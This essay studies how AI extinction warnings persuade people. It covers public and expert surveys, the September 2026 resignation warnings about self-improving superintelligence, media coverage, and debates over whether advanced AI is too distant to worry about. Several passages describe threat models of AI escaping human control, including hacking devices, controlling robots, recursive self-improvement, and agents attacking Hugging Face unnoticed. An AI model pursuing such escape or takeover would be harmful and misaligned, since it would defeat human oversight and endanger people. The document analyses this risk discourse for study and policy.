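Evidence on when the public expects advanced AI is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a spring 2026 survey about when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, and the experts' was 2030. If the public generally expects slower progress than experts do, expert forecasts will often sound too early. But *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that Americans surveyed in 2023 gave a median forecast of two years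 for AGI, so a forecast of 2026 would have been no earlier than about half of them already expected.

The two surveys may not conflict. A nurse impressed by ChatGPT in 2023 could say that AGI was two years away without believing that software would be doing her job by then. In that case, respondents would have doubted the text's claim about the mass replacement of workers by 2026, rather than the arrival of AGI. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible respondents found the experts' forecasts, so their explanation remains a guess. It is also awkward because a worker aged 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060, so even a credible date gives her little reason to fear for her own job. Chance explains the 2060 result at least as well as their explanation does.

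This experiment was about job loss, which limits how far its results apply to existential risk. A person may see a threat to her job as her own problem and not the government's, and can respond by retraining or saving, but neither would protect her from extinction. A date might therefore matter more when the danger is death, since an older person who doesn't expect to live until 2060 would still have reason to fear extinction in 2030. But it might matter less if people find extinction in 2030 even less believable than unemployment in 2026.

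Menon and Zhang also surveyed each person only once, so they could not track how anyone's views changed over time. Reading one paragraph is a weak substitute for hearing the same forecast for years from newspapers, colleagues and company executives. The year 2026 has since arrived, and teachers and nurses are still working. A new version of the experiment would therefore need new dates, and its participants would judge them after two more years of using AI and hearing predictions about it.

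### An evening at Harvard

People who worry about extinction usually try to persuade others with an argument about how it would happen. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

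*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that asked attendees the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline given and assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match completed surveys from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

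Respondents chose among seven probability ranges. The median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which overstates the change. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Respondents also became somewhat more confident in their estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

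Those who knew least about the subject moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. Before the event, familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates, so the newcomers did not just start lower and catch up. For a person who has heard little about AI risk, one hour supplies much of what she knows about it, while an expert has probably heard the arguments already. The fall among experts is based on two people and could easily be due to chance.

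The audience was very unusual. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more willing than most to take it seriously, and half of those present were not in the matched sample. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems, and that respondents may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after hearing the case for them. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure a little, but the speaker and the moderator also ran the study, so attendees could guess what answer at least one of them hoped for.

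The lack of a control group is the more serious problem. Random fluctuation can't explain the result, because it would move about as many people down as up, and the split was 29 to 6. But any serious talk about AI, or an hour spent thinking about the question among worried people, might have had a similar effect. If Kestin and Soares had randomly assigned half the audience to answer the second survey before the talk instead of after it, they could have ruled out the effect of answering twice. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of attending a talk, they would have needed to randomly assign some of the same people to a different talk.

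### Short arguments and short messages

Few studies have tested individual risk arguments separately on the public, and those are rough. In an informal survey described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked roughly 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. Each person then read one of eleven short texts and answered again. Because the question assumed that very advanced AI would be developed, the answers concern only whether it would cause these harms.

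The arguments had little effect. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged, and the average rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. In an earlier and much smaller round, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Any effect an advocate has when speaking alone may therefore disappear once an opponent can answer.

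One of the eleven texts was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Some respondents evidently rated texts without considering what they implied. Changes in the estimates were also hard to interpret. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

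Differences between the arguments are suggestive at best. Grace and Young don't say how they assigned readers to arguments, but an even split would have given each argument only about 45. The arguments that did best described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for instance because AI supplies catastrophic tools or speeds events up. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts accept, and a reader whose own estimate started at 24% could reasonably have found that reassuring.

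Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested shorter messages on a larger sample of 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, and existential risk came last.

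Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction failed because reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. They conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, because this will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers. Their test does not establish these explanations, because it compared messages without examining why people disliked them. It also measured which messages people prefer, not whether a message changes what they believe or do. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, alongside competing messages, whereas someone who reads an article about extinction in ordinary life may see no competing message. The ranking can also depend heavily on particular sentences. For example, one message about a chatbot therapist lowered the ranking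 of the whole mental health theme.

The two surveys agree on one point. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk in the message test, and arguments about catastrophic tools did better than those about hostile agents in Grace and Young's survey. The Quinnipiac poll also found more worry about misuse than about autonomous agents. Neither survey is strong, but they agree on this despite using different questions and methods. Advocates whose main fear is loss of control face a harder task than overall public concern suggests.

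### How to compare dates with mechanisms

Menon and Zhang found that moving a date by decades, with the threat held constant, had little or no effect on a large random sample. No study here shows that explaining a mechanism would have had more effect in the same conditions. The Harvard event is not a fair comparison, because its audience listened for an hour to an author whose book they had come to hear about, while Menon and Zhang's participants read a paragraph about jobs in a survey. The Harvard study also had no control group, and when Grace and Young gave ordinary Americans brief arguments, the average change was close to zero.

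A date may have little effect by itself. The ch1ances of arrival and harm multiply, so a date matters only to someone who already expects harm. If someone thinks superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 2% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, her total risk estimate is 0.6%. A forecast that persuades her to double the chance of arrival raises the total to 1.2%, which she will hardly notice. If an argument instead persuades her to raise the chance of harm to 10%, the total becomes 3%. For someone who starts with the same chance of arrival but a 50% chance of harm, the forecast adds 15 percentage points.

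A direct comparison would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read an argument that superhuman AI is likely by about 2030, another an argument about how such a system could escape human control, a third both arguments, and a fourth an equally long text about something else. The timing text would have to give reasons, such as how fast AI has improved, because comparing a bare year with a reasoned argument about harm would be unfair. Several writers should produce versions of each text so that the result doesn't depend on one version's wording. Adding a timing text that argues for 2060 would show whether people respond to how soon the date is or just to having a forecast.

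Some researchers have come fairly close. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have randomly assigned people to read about AI catastrophe, but mainly to learn whether this distracts them from present harms. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one randomly chosen group of AI experts read a vivid near-future scenario and another read a summary of the alignment problem.

After reading, participants should answer separate questions about arrival, harm and political priorities, and say how believable they found the text. The researchers should repeat all the questions a month later. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between people who read only about timing and those who read only about harm, each group needs about 1,570 people, or about 6,300 in all. Testing whether the timing text has a larger effect on people who have also read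 about the harm would take about twice as many people, assuming the interaction is also 0.1 standard deviations.

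## How commentators and politicians answered the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a warning that gave a date reached a far larger audience through social media and the news than these experiments had reached with a paragraph or a talk. Commentators, company executives and the president of the United States all responded to it.

### A resignation and a number

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which he had joined from OpenAI four months earlier. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also described AI developers as sincerely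 thinking their technology might wipe out humanity "by the end of the decade".

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* covers a second message, in which he said that current models pose minimal risk. He worried that recursive self-improvement, the cycle I. J. Good proposed in 1965, would produce superintelligence.

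Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that little of this was new. One difference was that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led the relevant research, had publicly agreed and given a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the warning as "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger backed it.

The blog SmarterArticles, in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), describes the days after the warnings. On September 9 the Guardian's Robert Booth examined how seriously to take them, consulting the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former British defence secretary Des Browne as well as sceptics. On September 12 Vox published Andrew Prokop's article "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". The same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favor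 of deliberately controlling how fast AI gains new capabilities. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

When a reporter asked President Trump on September 11 whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none. On September 14 he called the fears a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

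### What interviewers asked

Coxon gave interviews over the next several days and offered timelines in some of them. SmarterArticles reports that when Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC asked him for a timeline, he gave two years in the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. According to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), he told NBC that models might become very dangerous in about a year, that some people thought six months plausible, and that it could also take two or three years. In a Wall Street Journal interview summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he said things could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

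These dates are compatible with one another and with his original post, because a model can become dangerous before anyone loses control of it, and people can lose control well before it kills anyone. But a viewer who saw two of the interviews could easily have thought Coxon was changing his prediction.

Most of the interviewers whose questions are on record were more interested in how the harm would happen. On the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told Victoria Derbyshire that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. When she asked how AI could kill everyone, he replied that there were so many ways that "I don't think it's worth speculating". When she asked again for one example, he mentioned biological and computer viruses, cyberattacks, and chaos caused just by talking to people, according to The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response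 to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026).

Hinton's reluctance has a reasonable basis. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that Russell told the news agency AFP that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out probably couldn't give all the right answers. On this view, any particular story about extinction is likely to be wrong even if the danger is real. But without a story, listeners can examine only the speaker's authority and the number.

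Coxon was more forthcoming. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Scott Detrow asked him for "specifics of what this threat could look like". Coxon first addressed the idea that people could simply turn the system off. He described an AI that could hack into any device, do biological research far beyond what scientists can do, and control every robot at once. He told Andrew Marr on LBC, a British radio station, that a disaster in the next three years would most likely involve a biological weapon or a new virus. Infobae reports that he explained to CNN how software could affect the physical world, for example through laboratory robots or by emailing people.

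### What headlines chose

In a convenience sample of 20 English-language news headlines about the two men's warnings, seven include a year or a period of time, and two of those seven also include the 10% figure. Only two headlines refer to how the harm would happen: NPR's, which mentions AI "going rogue", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The other 11 mention neither when nor how it would happen, and four of them use Coxon's phrase about gambling with our lives.

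Some headlines give a date even though the article explains how a disaster could happen. LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'* mentions the biological weapon that Coxon described to Marr, but only in the text. Infobae, which is outside the English-language sample, also focused its headline on the date, although its article contains one of the fullest accounts of how Coxon thinks people could die.

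Editors also altered the dates. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036, the year in the headline *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?* But "the next decade" is easy to confuse with Coxon's "end of the decade", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were the same in every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the summer of 2030. (Hubinger may think the risk is higher in some years than in others, but he did not say so.)

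Interviews by NPR, LBC and Infobae and an AFP article in Prothom Alo each explain at least one way AI could kill or overpower people. The Associated Press report in Fortune and articles from Western Standard, Attack of the Fanboy and India.com give a probability, a deadline or both, and mention self-improving or uncontrolled AI, but don't explain how it would kill anyone. For each of the first four, a journalist had spoken to someone who could supply an explanation, while the other four relied mainly on what Coxon and Hubinger had posted. Those posts contained little explanation, and a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline notes that Hubinger did not spell out how AI could wipe people out. Eight articles are too few to estimate how often the press as a whole explained the danger.

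Some newsrooms followed up with more explanation. In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* (2026), Brett Neely, who edits the network's AI coverage, recalled working the following week on a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity and which of those fears are hyperbole. He said the story had changed the pace of NPR's coverage more than its approach.

### What the replies attacked

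Trump answered the warnings partly by citing an earlier prediction that came with a date. In a post quoted in RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026), he wrote that the people now warning about AI were the ones who had said "We’ll all be dead in 12 years because of Global Warming". The 12 years probably go back to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions had to fall by nearly half by 2030 to keep warming near 1.5°C. People later remembered this deadline for action as a prediction of when everyone would die. The writer Cal Newport gives a better example in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was "just months away from runaway recursive self-improvement".

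Few critics disputed the mechanism behind the warnings. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, came closest, telling AFP that "the situation is still controllable, and it can be managed". Coxon and Hubinger would agree about today's models. The disagreement is about whether people could control much more capable ones, and Abbass's remark does not explain how. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a meeting hosted by King Charles that companies should hold back an unsafe product and "keep engineering", according to Channel 4 News' *The race to control AI*. This assumes that a company will know when its product is unsafe, but RadarOnline cites reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked for about two months before anyone noticed.

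Far more people questioned the speakers' motives, and they had two incompatible theories. One was that the warnings were advertising. The full headline of Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) attributes them to "People Trying To Sell Us On AI". Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This answer is incomplete, because RadarOnline reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI, but calling for limits on AI development would probably not raise their price.

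The other theory was that campaigners for regulation had planned the whole thing. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, describes an "orchestrated launch of a panic". A podcaster quoted in French in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) cited as evidence that Coxon's account had almost no earlier activity, that people from three organisations that campaign on AI spread his posts within 15 minutes, and that the Wall Street Journal published its article minutes before the posts appeared. According to Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, Coxon said he had made the decision alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some coordination therefore seems likely, but that does not affect whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

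The same podcaster made the better point that Coxon had released no documents or data. Coxon's main evidence, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. In October he told Jon Stewart that internal forecasts for models due early in 2027 had also alarmed him, but outsiders cannot check those. He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. Calling him a "whistleblower" is misleading because he was mostly drawing a conclusion from public facts.

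Other critics thought the warnings took attention from worse problems. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the deadlier reality is that "our public interest regulators no longer function". If he is right, people who fear superintelligence have more reason to worry, since a regulator would have to enforce the rules they are asking for.

Trump also objected on competitive grounds, saying on September 11 that he worried about the "very bad position" the United States would be in if it lost the AI race. Coxon accepts much of this reasoning. He thinks companies keep going because each expects the others to, and he told LBC that he wants an international agreement, possibly with limits on the computing power used for training. The main question is whether China would accept one. Channel 4 News reports that President Xi Jinping does not intend to slow down,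 and Newsit reports that China dismissed the executives' concerns as scaremongering.

Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not answered the question "What are we supposed to do about it?" Coxon had in fact written that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but that is a task for governments and gives an anxious reader nothing to do. The engineer Jake Gold objected to the 10% figure. His *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one.

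Forecasts of this kind vary enormously. The Irish Times cites a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200, and a larger study in which the estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that "we are clueless", but also thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. Gold's objection applies to that second view, because a lack of evidence about the probability is no more reason to think it low than high.

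### If the date moved by ten years

Suppose that Coxon had written "by 2040" and Hubinger had placed his 10% in the decade after 2036. Most of the replies would still apply:

| Target | Reply | Effect of a date ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Date | RadarOnline, quoting Trump: earlier prophets of doom were wrong | Survives, since it can be used against any date |
| Date | Newport: an insider expected runaway self-improvement within months in 2023 | Loses most of its force, because the new warning allows many years |
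| Mechanism | Prothom Alo, quoting Abbass: the situation is still controllable | Weakens, because control in 2026 is poor evidence about 2040 |
| Motive | Wonkette: the warnings help to sell AI | Weakens slightly, because a distant danger does less to excite investors now |
| Motive | Thorne: campaigners orchestrated the panic | Survives |
| Priority | Bode: failing regulators are the deadlier problem | Survives and gets stronger |
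| Rivals | SmarterArticles, quoting Trump: losing the AI race would be very bad | Survives, unless the extra years produce an agreement |
| Number | Gold: nobody has a basis for the 10% | Survives |

The delay would matter more to Coxon's own argument. He told NBC, according to Infobae, that if building AI safely takes ten years and competition leaves only two, companies will cut corners. With 12 years, the companies in his example would have enough time, provided they used the extra years for safety and didn't just start racing later. A well-supported case for a later date would therefore have been a serious reply to the urgency of his warning, though it would not have settled what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do.

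### From September to November

Trump softened his tone during the autumn. He said in September that the dangers "won't happen", then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

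He had moved from denying the danger to calling it manageable. "Bad elements" could mean lost jobs, terrorists with engineered viruses, or machines that escape control, so it is unclear from these remarks whether he had accepted any particular mechanism. His argument about China was the same in November as in September.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had less reason to change their minds. According to SmarterArticles, they announced their plan to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Hubinger had singled out this step in the mechanism. Casar may have come to see it as the most dangerous step, or he may have thought a narrower ban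 was more likely to pass. Sanders became more urgent and by early December was calling AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more explicit than Trump about how the danger might arise. On November 30 he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His statement does not show whether he had thought differently before September.

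Amodei made his proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Casar's ban, the waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, but it would slow the process rather than forbid it. It would help only if evaluators could find dangerous behaviour within two or three months, far less than the ten years in Coxon's example.

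David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had responded similarly to the September proposals. According to Channel 4 News, they suspected a plot to crush smaller AI companies.

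## The objection that advanced AI is too far away

Few of the replies to Coxon and Hubinger depended on superintelligence being far away. Ten years earlier, some leading AI researchers said their main reason for not worrying was that advanced AI was too far off. This timing objection works only if advanced AI is far off and people lose little by preparing later.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version when he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared working to prevent it with working on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise the planet in a few hundred years, and pollution there might one day kill some of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Is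 AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". According to Fortune (2016), he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

Ng explained his Mars comparison in the interview by saying that he could not see how to do anything useful yet. Human-level AI, he said, would need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015. Anyone trying to make it safe would therefore be working without knowing its design, which would be a problem even if it were only 30 years away.

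The Mars comparison assumes that the harm would be mild as well as distant. Overcrowding happens slowly and visibly, so the colonists could start dealing with it after it began. People who fear losing control of AI expect it to happen quickly and leave no second chance.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the objection with data by asking fellows of the main American AI association when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

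In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that the survey had asked only about a date. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", although he thought the danger serious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) was Etzioni's main target, also thought the danger serious. Bostrom thought the experts he had surveyed put too little weight on late dates, and he wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

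Bostrom had also asked leading researchers about outcomes. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. (That figure combines existential catastrophe with much milder disappointments, so it is weaker evidence of fear than it sounds.)

Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Distance alone is a poor reason to ignore a danger, but climate scientists can measure warming that has already happened, and in 2016 nobody could measure anything comparable for superintelligence. Etzioni answered that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data and that "time will tell". He disputed the urgency more than the danger itself. Inverse reports that he thought it reasonable to consider malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years.

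In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell later made the same point with a story, which Time's *Stuart Russell* retells. A superior alien civilization emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. Most readers will agree that humanity should start preparing at once. But the aliens in the story are certain to come, and few people are certain that superintelligence will. The story also doesn't address Ng's difficulty, because the aliens don't say what they are like or how to prepare for them.

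### What waiting costs

Russell told Time that the important question is which comes first, general-purpose AI or a way to make it safe. The answer depends on when people start preparing. Suppose that preparation takes 20 years, and that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 65% chance within 40. If people start now, there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive before they are ready. If they wait 20 years to start, the chance rises to 65%.

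Someone with this forecast gives AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years, so she could truthfully have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Although she thinks AGI is probably distant, waiting would still more than double her chance of being unready.

The risk added by waiting also depends on the harm claim. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AGI arrives before the safeguards and 10% if it arrives after them. Waiting raises the chance that AGI arrives first by 35 percentage points, which adds 0.35 × 0.10, or 3.5 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe. If Melanie Mitchell is right to reject the harm claim, waiting adds little risk. It also adds little if Ng was right about the dates, because AGI would then have almost no chance of arriving in the next 40 years.

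The decision does not get easier if 20 years pass without AGI. This has a 70% chance of happening, and in half of those cases AGI arrives within the following 20 years. A person who starts preparing at that point has a 50% chance of being unready, compared with 30% for someone who starts today.

### If early work is wasted

The best argument for waiting is Ng's point that early work is less productive. Suppose preparation requires 20 years of useful work, but nobody knows what AGI will look like until year 20, and only half of the work done before then turns out to be useful. The first 20 years then achieve ten years' worth of preparation, and the remaining ten years' worth takes until year 30.

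| Share of early work that proves useful | Preparation finished | Chance that AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| All | Year 20 | 30% |
| Half | Year 30 | 50% |
| A quarter | Year 35 | 57.5% |
| None | Year 40 | 65% |

If none of the early work is useful, people who started early are no safer than people who waited, and they have wasted 20 years of money and talent. They may even be worse off if they have committed to a wrong theory of what advanced AI will be like.

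But the argument holds only if nearly all of the early work is worthless. If a quarter of it is useful, starting now lowers the chance of being unready by 7.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 0.75 of a percentage point. That would easily justify paying a few hundred researchers, though it would be a much weaker case for stopping a whole industry.

Later work may go faster because researchers will have real systems to study. But if people wait until year 20 and then need only five years to prepare, they still have about a 40% chance of being unprepared when AGI arrives. Even if they could prepare overnight, the chance would be at least 30%, because AGI may arrive before year 20.

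Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the productivity argument in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He wrote that anyone who knows of nothing to do should first spend two hours by the clock trying to think of something. He also cited three papers, one with Dario Amodei as first author, that proposed safety research people could already do. The papers showed that researchers could find problems to work on, but nobody in 2017 could know how much of the work would apply to 2026 systems.

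### Waiting for a signal

Etzioni also proposed waiting for signs that AGI is near instead of waiting a fixed number of years, in a later article that *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. He called these signs "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas, and his examples included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and passing limited versions of the Turing test. He argued that when AI reached one of these milestones, there would still be ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must never do.

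Waiting for a warning sign before preparing works only if the sign appears early enough to leave time to prepare. If preparation takes 20 years and the sign appears five years before AGI, people who waited for it will be unready no matter when AGI arrives.

Yudkowsky had already argued in his essay that there would be no agreed signal that AGI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. He thought people hesitate because they fear looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm helps, even though it is often false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to be more like smoke under a door, which people can always explain away.

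Experts close to a breakthrough have also failed to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he acknowledged that other people had said "fifty years" and been right. He concluded that a technology feels equally distant in both situations, so the feeling is weak evidence of when it will arrive. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions that AGI will come soon as well as confident predictions that it won't. But the timing objection depends on confidence that AGI is far away, whereas preparing makes sense as long as nobody can rule out that it is near.

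Yudkowsky's prediction has partly held up. AI has since mastered Winograd schemas, the Turing-style tests on Etzioni's list in which a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Neither event produced agreement that AGI was close. But Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish, and by September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly discussing how to slow down.

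### What experts told Field

The objection was still common among AI researchers in the mid-2020s. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. He defined AGI strictly, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86.

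Field found that many respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Belief that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated highly with other beliefs in the survey, though Field doesn't include it among the three that define the tool view. But people in industry agreed more than academics that AI will be a tool without goals, and agreed less that AGI is too far away to worry about.

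Among respondents, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have held both views, which look contradictory. Some may have been thinking of risks that don't require AGI, such as engineered viruses. Others may have felt as Ng did about the committees.

Field's experiment with short texts, mentioned earlier, had four groups, one of which read a news article that didn't mention AGI. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on respondents' views, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Comparing final answers between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, far larger than most effects in the experiments on the public. Comparing each person's answers before and after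 reading is more sensitive, but Field's result still rules out little more than a dramatic effect.

The sample is weak. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The 42% is therefore a rough figure, and it predates the progress of 2026.

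### Where the dates stand in late 2026

Most forecasters in the past two years underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI most. Researchers did somewhat better, but in December 2024 more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in the autumn of 2026. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

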